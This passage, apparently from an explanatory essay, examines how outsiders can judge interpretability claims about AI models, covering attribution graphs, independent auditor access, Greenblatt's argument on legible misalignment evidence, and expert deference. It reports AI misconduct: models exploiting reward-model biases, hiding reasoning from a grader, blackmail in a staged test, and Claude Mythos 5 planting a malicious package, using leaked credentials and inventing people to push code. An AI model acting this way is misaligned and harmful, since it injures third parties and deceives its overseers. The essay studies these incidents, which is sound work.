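After step 3, the output matches the original model's exactly because the error nodes guarantee it, much as a household budget always balances if it has a line for "other". The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. A more useful question is how much of the answer passes through the error nodes, because nobody can interpret those.

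The calculation in step 4 is simple because fixing the attention shares turns the input to each feature into a plain sum. Each contribution is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight of its connection to the later one. With invented numbers, the input to a "say Austin" feature might look like this:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
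| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas", directly | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

The "Austin" feature becomes active if its total input is above its threshold. Half of the input here comes from "Texas". Setting "Texas" to 0 would leave a total of 2.0, which might still be enough to activate "Austin". Setting it to −4 would bring the total down to 0 and switch "Austin" off. Lindsey and colleagues use negative values like this when they suppress features.

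The real graph for the Dallas prompt shows both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut. The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Claude complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not have chosen them to fit the results.

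The simplified diagrams leave out much of the computation. Step 5 typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections can remain. Lindsey and colleagues describe the final boxes and arrows as subjective simplifications. Graphs also can't explain why attention goes where it does, because the method takes the attention shares as given. When the small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the attention heads directed attention.

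The published graphs come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues write that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A reader can check a graph's labels against the passages they are based on and look for strong connections that the simplified diagram omits, but can't make graphs for the other prompts or repeat the swap from Texas to California.

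*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises a more technical objection. In a toy model whose true mechanism is known, the transcoder reproduced the behaviour but turned a circuit with several steps into a sum of one-step circuits. A feature in an early layer can contribute directly to every later layer, and training the transcoder to keep few features active encourages it to skip the steps between. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, where transcoders that write to a single layer sometimes suggest a very different circuit from the cross-layer version for the same behaviour.

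This flaw hides steps, so it is unlikely to explain the extra step through Texas. It is a bigger problem for someone who sees only a shortcut in a graph and concludes that the model didn't reason.

### Trying the method on open models

Outsiders can't draw new graphs for Claude, but they can for other models. The free program *circuit-tracer* computes a graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user set features to any value and see how the output changes. It works only with models for which somebody has already trained transcoders. People can also make graphs on Neuronpedia without installing anything. Users had generated more than 7,000 there by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the results.

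| Model | Text | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" | "Texas" features, then "say Austin" features, as well as shortcuts |
| Llama-3.2-1B | "Because the suspect changed the file" | Features that track where a clause ends; changing them changes how the model continues |
| GPT-2 | "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" | Several rules of thumb that favour numbers above 11 |

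The sentence in the Llama example is ambiguous because it could continue with "he was arrested", in which case the suspect changed the file, or with "was discarded", in which case someone discarded the file. An intervention that moves the model from one reading to the other is good evidence that the features matter, and a linguist could judge whether the new continuation fits.

The GPT-2 result is less tidy. Some features were active only for years ending close to 11 and favoured larger numbers. Others favoured large numbers whatever the year, which works better than guessing but is often wrong. One favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These findings also differed somewhat from what earlier researchers had found with another method. The difference may arise partly because training encourages the transcoder to use narrow features.

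Addition is a clearer example of the same problem. Other researchers have presented evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show features for particular combinations of inputs, as if the model looked up the answer in a table. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures. A graph can show how a model gets from 57 + 39 to 96, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In many other cases, the error nodes were too prominent for anyone to trace the circuit.

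The replications are not entirely independent. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme released *circuit-tracer*, and several Anthropic researchers helped write the review. But EleutherAI, a research group, and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the company's version. Separate code is useful because it is unlikely to repeat a bug such as the one that distorted the 2021 diagram of induction heads.

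These results support the method more than they support any claim about Claude. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the method is sound and, if it is, an 80% chance that Anthropic applied it correctly and described Claude accurately. Ignoring the chance that the claim about Claude is right by luck, the reader should give it a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If replications on open models raise the first figure to 95%, that probability rises to 76%. More replications can't raise it above 80%, because they barely change the second figure.

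Gemma-2-2B, for example, takes the same two steps from Dallas to Austin that Claude does. But when Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave it the line about the carrot, they found no sign that it planned its rhyme. The method worked on Gemma both times, but only one of the two claims about Claude carried over. A reader who had seen only the Dallas result might have expected both to carry over.

### Access and skill

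Outsiders who get access to a model's internals also need the tools and training to interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues write that the raw data behind their graphs isn't particularly useful without a good interface. A trained person can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two, though checking it takes longer. Someone without that training may learn little from the same data, even with much more time.

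One way to test auditors is to give them a model with a deliberately planted problem, because then there is a right answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied such a model. Its hidden goal was to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their biases. To the researchers' surprise, features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the conversation had nothing to do with them. A user would see only the answers, not the features. However, the researchers already knew about the goal when they interpreted the features, so we can't infer from this result how likely a stranger with the same access would be to discover the goal.

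A fair test of how much access matters needs several teams at each level of access, or several models with different hidden goals so that each team can work at each level. If one team with the weights outperforms another with only a chat window, the first team may just be more skilled. The two teams can't swap access and test the same model again, because they would already know its hidden goal.

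A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, even with full access. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an audit would detect 30% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.97

or about 7%. The 30% is invented, but Lindsey and colleagues say much the same about their own method. They think it very likely that it would miss important computations, so finding no problem should reassure people only a little.

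### What evaluators can demand

Companies can give outsiders access voluntarily. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including cybersecurity and loss of control over AI systems, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. In September, he promised that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators to work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Working inside a company could mean anything from attending meetings to running experiments on the model. Evaluators would need to read and change activations to check a claim like the one about Dallas, and they would need the freedom to publish unwelcome results for their work to help readers.

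The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for this work, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

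An auditor can often check whether a company followed its own procedures without examining the model itself, so a right to necessary materials doesn't clearly include weights or activations. The case for access would be stronger if the company's safety procedures relied on an interpretability test, because an auditor could argue that nobody can assess the procedure without the data behind it. The auditor must also follow the developer's security protocols, and no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper (2026).

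The European Commission has much broader powers under the AI Act, which lets it evaluate general-purpose models to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

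The regulation names model weights. It also includes access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which seems to cover both reading and changing activations, though it doesn't use that word. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and it may require the company to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. As written, these powers are enough to test all four layers of a claim about a closed model.

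However, the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could probably test an interpretability claim if a company used it to argue that a model was safe, but not out of scientific curiosity alone. The regulation also doesn't mention earlier versions of a model. Uuk had asked for explicit access to versions without safety measures, and comparing Claude before and after its training as an assistant would need similar access.

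The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Uuk criticized the draft for not requiring these experts to declare their interests, and the final text does. It also directs the Commission to consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many qualified people, since the field is small and much of the experience is inside the companies. Uuk therefore proposed a transitional period until August 2028 in which experts could come straight from a developer.

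Uuk also asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. The final regulation does not require this, and it binds the experts to confidentiality. An expert could repeat the swap from Texas to California on Claude and find that it fails, but readers of Anthropic's paper would learn this only if the Commission told them.

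## Can evidence from inside a model persuade people who cannot read it?

If the Commission did publish such a result, most of the people who would have to act on it could not check it themselves. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that they would act if doing so required large sacrifices. He argued this in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, published by Redwood Research in April 2025. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and evidence is legible if people outside a small circle of experts can understand it and find it convincing.

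### Greenblatt's argument

People who worry about misalignment often hope that someone will catch a model doing something terrible, and that the evidence will persuade those in charge to withdraw the model or spend much more on safety. But a misaligned model may not have done anything terrible yet, or it may do harm too subtly for anyone to notice. Some researchers therefore hope to use activations alone to show that such a model is misaligned.

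Greenblatt tests this idea on a very favourable case. Suppose researchers have trained an extra component that reads a model's activations and gives honest answers about the consequences of the model's actions. For one action, the answer is that the consequences would be very bad and probably not accidental, but no human can see how the action would cause them, even after hearing an explanation. Greenblatt doesn't think this answer would trigger a strong response, even if theory and experiment supported the method extremely well. He expects the same of a deception probe that becomes more active when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He concludes that evidence will prompt strong action only if it rests at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even solid behavioural evidence may not be enough.

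The argument depends on a premise about how decision-makers react, which Greenblatt illustrates but barely defends. One reader suggested looking at what moved governments to act on tobacco or on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Still, some arithmetic makes the premise plausible. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a probe flags 90% of misaligned models. How worrying a flag is then depends on how often the probe also flags harmless models.

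| False alarms among harmless models | Chance that the model is misaligned after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 17% |

The people who built the probe may believe the first row. An executive who would lose revenue by withdrawing the model can insist on the last. Proving the executive wrong is hard because counting false alarms requires a large set of realistic models that everyone agrees are harmless. If investigators instead have a log of the model copying its weights to an outside server, the executive has to offer an innocent explanation for it, which other people can judge.

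Untrained people may also believe a deception probe too readily, much as irrelevant neuroscience impressed participants in the experiments by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues. But Greenblatt's prediction is about people who would lose a lot by agreeing, and those participants had nothing to lose.

Companies sometimes take expensive steps without first catching a model misbehaving. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety projects. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But this is a weak counterexample, because the reason he gave, a higher standard of safety, isn't evidence from inside a model either, and Anthropic had spent part of the summer investigating break-ins by its own models.

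### What internal evidence can do anyway

Greenblatt thinks research on internals can help in other ways, most directly by leading researchers to behaviour that everyone recognizes as bad. For example, a probe may point them to an input that triggers it. They would then have to show that they hadn't searched too hard for that input, because enough searching might make any model look misaligned.

Evidence that convinces only some people can still change what those people do. Employees who believe a model is misaligned can watch it more closely, as long as this doesn't cost the company much. Companies could also commit themselves in advance. Greenblatt imagines a binding contract that takes effect when a detector goes off. It would amount to a bet between people who worry more about misalignment and people who worry less, and the two sides would have to argue about false alarms before either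 knew whom the result would hurt.

He also suggests using a detector to develop remedies, by trying different ones and seeing which stop the alarm. One reader of the essay asked whether any detector would keep working when used this way, since the model might stay misaligned and just become harder to detect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026) describes how that could happen with a simple probe. If training penalizes use of the direction that represents a concept, it can rotate the concept to a different direction or spread it over several, rather than remove it.

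In a later edit, Greenblatt added that internal evidence can support one interpretation of a model's behaviour over another. If a model has sabotaged research, its activations might help show whether it did so because it is dangerously misaligned. He would accept such evidence as a minor or moderate part of the case against the model, but wouldn't want the case to depend on it.

Several readers replied that hardly anyone plans to rely on internal evidence alone. If a good deception probe went off, researchers would investigate until they found misconduct or showed that the alarm was false. If so, Greenblatt is right about a situation that should seldom arise. It would arise with a model careful enough to do nothing wrong during the investigation, which is the kind that worries him most.

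Another reader compared probes to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes act on such a recording and treat a patient who shows no outward signs, because many earlier patients with the same pattern later fell ill. Greenblatt partly agrees. He writes that a reading of a model's malign reasoning could be enough if the reasoning also predicted what the model did. But he thinks this would have to happen many times, with models that companies really use, before it made later alarms much more convincing.

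A more modest reply is that interpretability researchers should treat the essay as a challenge to communicate better. For example, they could publish how often a probe raises an alarm in ordinary use and how often misconduct followed. An official can understand both figures without knowing what a probe is.

### Are behavioural tests easier to judge?

Archie Chaudhury wants regulators to rely on internal evidence much more than Greenblatt expects them to. In *Interpretability is the best path to alignment*, he proposes that audits of powerful models include a "mechanistic report", in which developers show that they understand the circuits behind safety-critical capabilities.

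A commenter under the post objected that outsiders couldn't judge such a report. They could read a published behavioural test and decide whether they agreed with the interpretation, but they would have to study the technical details to do the same for a circuit analysis. The commenter thought this would be a problem even if everyone at Anthropic meant well, because people can fool themselves into thinking they understand a system, especially when their methods are sophisticated.

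A second commenter replied that behavioural tests are arguably even less useful when a misaligned model reasons in vectors that nobody can read. This commenter also doubted that a false insight would go unnoticed for long, because researchers could check the method on weaker models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train, so a laboratory could train hundreds of variants of it for less than 10^27. That would catch a method that fails on small models, but not one that fails only on large ones. (Chaudhury wrote neither comment. He later agreed with a different critic that interpretability probably doesn't get us to a solution so far.)

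The second commenter's worry has since become more pressing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who reads a model's written reasoning will miss more if the model needs fewer written steps to plan something.

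The documents that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview include a case of this. During one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the program grading it, but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The case supports both commenters, because the scratchpad alone would not have revealed the reasoning, and people who read only Anthropic's account can't tell how much of the claim that the model "reasoned about hiding its actions" was measured and how much is a label applied to the measurements.

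The first commenter also makes behavioural tests sound easier to judge than they are, although lay readers can recognise some bad behaviour without help. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had tried to attack real third parties during its cybersecurity tests. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

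The numbers are harder to interpret. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. It also reports that Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulated runs of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind 17 of the 19 actions. Both figures can be correct. The 122 runs may have included many with better-behaved models. The starting point can matter even more. If 10 of 100 runs reach a point where an attack is tempting, and the model attacks in eight of those ten, the attack rate is 8% when counted from the beginning and 80% when the model is restarted at the tempting point.

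Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had also deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary customers. Once someone points out these choices, lay readers can understand each of them more easily than a transcoder, but they are unlikely to learn about them from a headline.

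Nanda doesn't think either kind of evidence will be highly reliable against a superintelligent model without fundamental breakthroughs. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he recommends using both on the models that concern us now, which are powerful but not superintelligent, because flawed methods can still be useful.

### A staged blackmail case

One experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined the two kinds of evidence. Anthropic's researchers put the model in a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone, and found that its internal representations marked the situation as fictional. When they suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved in some runs.

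How much such a result means depends on the controls, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suppressed | 50 | 0 |
| "Fictional" representations suppressed | 50 | 6 |
| Unrelated representations suppressed equally strongly | 50 | 1 |

Six against none is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03), but six against one could well be (p = 0.11). With these figures, we couldn't rule out that any disturbance of this size makes the model behave worse, though ten times as many runs at the same rates would be enough to do so.

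A reader who doesn't know how researchers suppress a representation can still conclude from the real experiment that good behaviour in a staged test is weaker evidence than it looks. The model may be behaving well partly because it takes the situation for fiction. The reader can also read what the model wrote when it misbehaved and decide whether it was really misconduct. Greenblatt hopes internal methods will be used this way, to produce behaviour that other people can judge.

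However, it doesn't follow that Claude would blackmail someone in a real office. Suppressing a representation may put the model in a state that never occurs otherwise. It also matters how many representations the researchers tried to suppress before they found some that led to misconduct.

### What was the model thinking?

Developers now use evidence about a model's reasoning to explain real incidents as well as staged ones. In his December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in investigating such incidents. He sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", and says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

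The main example is a series of break-ins during cybersecurity exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The package was installed 15 times, and in one case a security company's scanner exposed login details, which the model used to get into a company database.

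Everyone agreed on these facts fairly early, but Anthropic's explanation of them changed. In July, it called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (Forkast, 2026). It also told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

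The difference matters to people deciding what to do. If the configuration was the whole problem, better isolation solves it, but if the model is reckless, it may do harm wherever it has access to something valuable. Behaviour alone left both explanations open, so Anthropic's researchers read the models' written reasoning, questioned the models, and reran the incidents from certain points in a simulated environment. Anthropic published the results in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* gives the following figures for Mythos 5.

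| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Reran the incident | The model took the responses to its commands as real 1% of the time and as simulated 72% of the time, and ignored the question otherwise |
| Showed the responses on their own to separate copies of the model | The copies judged 79% of them to be real |
| Asked the model why it had acted | It answered that it was in a simulation 56% of the time |
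| Added stronger evidence that the environment was real | It acknowledged possible real harm in 17% of reruns, compared with 10% before |
| Told it directly that its actions affected the real internet | It never carried out the attack |

The comparison between 1% and 79% is the most informative, and a reader can follow it without mathematics. The model could recognize real systems, so the evidence can't simply have been too obscure. But unlike the original, the separate copies had no task to finish and had been asked for a judgement. A reader can't tell from the two figures alone which difference mattered.

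Questioning the model in the middle of its task helps a little. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the model acknowledged the risk just after deciding to publish the package, and less and less as it went on. So it could still recognize the danger while it had a task to finish. It also acknowledged more when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its answers are harder to interpret because they depend on who it is told will read them.

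Nearly all of this evidence consists of words that the model wrote, which anyone can read. Anthropic warns, however, that written reasoning leaves things out and that the wording of a question changes the answer. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences that non-specialists can read. It warns that these tools can confabulate, so a clear sentence may not describe what the activations represent. A lay reader could easily find such a sentence more convincing than a list of feature activations, even though it may be no more accurate.

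"The model thought it was a test" is an especially hard explanation to assess because it can account for both good and bad behaviour. Recognizing a fiction seems to have helped keep Claude from misbehaving in the blackmail scenario, while believing in a simulation seems to have made harm easier in the break-ins. Testing the explanation requires an experiment that changes the belief and keeps everything else the same. Telling Mythos 5 that the internet was real comes fairly close to this, and the attacks stopped.

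Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it searched its training environments without finding a definitive root cause. The public account therefore describes the misconduct in more detail but does not explain what caused it.

### Who checked the explanation?

Anthropic depended on Claude for part of its investigation. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. Claude found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. A reader might reasonably ask how many incidents Claude would have found if some had been planted in those transcripts as a test.

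Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. Anthropic says METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Transcripts are enough to check most of the figures in the table, but not to check a claim about activations.

Anthropic reports an improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, with severely harmful actions falling from roughly 80% of simulated runs to about 30%, according to eWeek. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because the models notice they are being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

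The method from the blackmail experiment might show which explanation is right. Counting harmful actions can't, because both explanations predict that they will fall. If researchers suppressed the representations that mark a situation as a test and the rate of harmful actions rose from 30% back towards 80%, awareness of the test would explain much of the improvement. If the rate stayed near 30%, and researchers had shown that the suppression worked, better training would be the more likely explanation. A lay person could understand either result, but outsiders can't run the experiment. They may not even be able to repeat the behavioural tests before a release, since Anthropic kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

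OpenAI has gone further in letting outsiders examine its models' internals. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with four organisations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside the company to analyse those internals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will send a team of six for four months. Among other claims, it will assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. The second commenter under Chaudhury's post doubted something similar.

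Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

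## How can a non-specialist decide whom or what to rely on?

Most people who read Apollo's reports on OpenAI can't repeat the tests, so they must decide how far to believe Apollo. Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether one person can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

### When is it rational to defer?

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig defends relying on what other people know. Suppose Ann has evidence for a claim and Ben has none, but Ben has good reasons to think her evidence is good. Hardwig argues that Ben can then rationally believe the claim, even if he could never understand the evidence. Hardwig himself, for example, believes that relativity is correct, but after struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspects he could never follow the proof. He argues that people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would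 end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, because nobody has the time or talent to examine all the evidence that matters to them.

However, Ben's reasons are about Ann and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. A chain of people, each relying on the next, therefore has to end with someone who has that evidence. For the claim that Claude has something like a global workspace, a reader might rely on a journalist, who relies on Dehaene and Naccache, who rely on Anthropic. Asking another neuroscientist may make the chain more reliable, but it will still end at Anthropic.

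Hardwig expects experts to be right more often than lay people about questions that take long, systematic inquiry, provided that such inquiry can answer them. Interpretability takes long inquiry, but specialists dispute how much it can yet tell us about large models. If several circuits fit all the available evidence, even a researcher who knows the methods thoroughly may have no better idea than a newcomer which circuit is the real one. A lay reader can then reasonably withhold belief, though this is no reason to prefer an explanation of their own.

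### Evidence about the expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that lay people need not trust experts blindly. He lists five kinds of evidence that can help them choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns similar ideas into criteria that anyone with an internet connection can apply. She asks whether speakers are trained and active in the relevant field, whether they are honest, whether they handle evidence responsibly, and whether the experts agree. She counts it against speakers if they have a conflict of interest, avoid peer review, or keep repeating a claim without answering those who have refuted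 it.

Her main example was climate science, which has thousands of researchers, established journals and regular international assessments. Interpretability has much less of this, so each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is weaker.

#### Arguments

Only experts can judge some of the statements in an expert's argument, such as a claim about what a particular attention head does. Goldman calls these statements esoteric and those that outsiders can check exoteric. When an argument is mostly esoteric, a lay reader can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers them all and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge because people can practise them. They are even poorer signs now that language models can produce fluent replies to almost anything.

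Interpretability researchers often argue in public, but an outsider may never find the argument. Lan and colleagues complain that useful criticism is scattered over blog comments, social media threads, Discord servers and private messages, some of which will disappear. For example, one researcher retested the famous Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 with a stricter method called causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The proposed circuit recovered only a fraction of the original difference in scores. The researcher, who was unsure how to interpret the numbers, reported them in a LessWrong comment that people who read only the original paper wouldn't see.

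A reader who finds both sides of an argument still has to judge whether a reply answers the objection, and could easily mistake a change of subject for a rebuttal.

#### Agreement

It seems natural to side with the larger group, but Goldman shows that this can be a mistake. He compares how likely the experts' endorsements are if the claim is true with how likely they are if it is false. For two experts, X and Y, the ratio is

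P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)

Y's opinion adds support to X's only if the second fraction is greater than 1, meaning that Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. Source X endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so X's endorsement raises the probability to 75%. If a second source, Y, also endorses the claim, how much that adds depends on how Y came to agree.

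| How Y decides, once X has endorsed the claim | Y agrees if it is true | Y agrees if it is false | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats X | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Usually repeats X, without checking | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Checks part of X's work | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| Runs a separate experiment | 90% | 30% | 90% |

Adding a hundred more people like Y in the first two rows would leave the probability at 75%. This is roughly what happened with the neuron that responds to cats and cars, which many researchers cited as proof of polysemanticity without re-examining it. Shared software can create the same kind of dependence.

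It therefore helps to know what the second expert did before agreeing. Goldman argues that agreement adds evidence if the second expert reached the conclusion by a separate route, or examined the first expert's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed, and found that those objections failed. Nanda's team did something like the former when it built its own lens for Qwen, although its results are only indirect evidence about Claude. A reader can't learn how someone came to agree from their signature on an open letter or an enthusiastic post on the day of publication.

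#### Appraisals and credentials

A degree is a fairly weak sign of skill in a field this young. Many researchers learn from free courses and online forums, and a master's student can discover something about GPT2-XL that interests professors. Peer review also filters less than an outsider might expect. According to *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), reviewers of AI research often lack the time or resources to run the code, so they judge the written account. They also have more and more to read. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 1,420 submissions in 2013 and 21,575 in 2025.

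Anthropic publishes its best-known interpretability papers on its own website without journal review, which should count against them by Anderson's criterion. But it published outside researchers' comments alongside the paper on induction heads, and its researchers published a correction when they found the bug in their diagram. A reader who rejected everything outside the journals would miss much of the field's central work and would still have both of the contradictory papers on group multiplication.

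Appraisals can also come from people who follow a field closely without doing research in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a subject with specialists in their own terms without being able to carry out their experiments. Collins acquired it by spending decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. Goldman also allows a weak sense of "expert" that covers people who know the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it, even if they are wrong about the main questions.

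An intermediary of this kind may be more useful to a journalist or an official than the leading specialist. The blogger who warned against comparing 1.7% with 90% played this role for his readers. But the reader then has to decide whether the intermediary knows enough. One check is to ask specialists on both sides of a dispute whether the intermediary has described their position correctly, since they can often agree about that even when they disagree about the answer.

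#### Interests

Information about interests is often the easiest kind to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone falsified results, since companies may have funded better drugs, but a patient would still have good reason to ask who sponsored a report.

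A similar count for interpretability would compare developers' claims about their own models with outsiders' claims about the same models. This isn't possible for closed models, because outsiders can't make interpretability claims about them.

A non-specialist who looks for experts with no connection to the developer will find few, because the field is small and researchers move between companies, review each other's drafts and apply to the same funders. Goldman also describes a bias that comparing individual experts can't reveal. A whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders, because it competes with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. Almost everyone qualified to assess an interpretability claim benefits if people think interpretability works. Critics from other fields don't share this interest, but they may have reasons to play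 down a competitor.

#### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because non-specialists can sometimes check a statement later that they can't check now. In 2001, an ordinary person could not judge whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to tell. An astronomer whose earlier predictions have repeatedly come true has therefore shown real knowledge, even to people who know no astronomy.

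Predictions about a model's behaviour work the same way. If researchers say that a model will make a certain odd mistake, or that it will stop refusing when they switch off a feature, others can see whether it does. But others can't directly observe whether a feature stands for a plan, or whether a set of vectors resembles a workspace. A laboratory with an excellent record of predicting outputs might therefore still have a poor record of identifying what causes them.

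Track records are also short. A laboratory whose five testable predictions all came true may still be right only 55% of the time, because a laboratory with that accuracy has a 5% chance of getting all five right. For 20 correct predictions out of 20, the same calculation gives 86%. Someone also has to count the failed predictions, which the laboratory may never have announced.

Changes of mind are hard to judge. Cammarata no longer believes what he wrote about the cat and car neuron in 2020, and Anthropic changed its account of why its models broke into other companies' systems. Each change counts against the earlier claim, but a reader who judged sources only by how often they reversed themselves would rank people who recheck their work below people who never do.

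### Reviewing after publication

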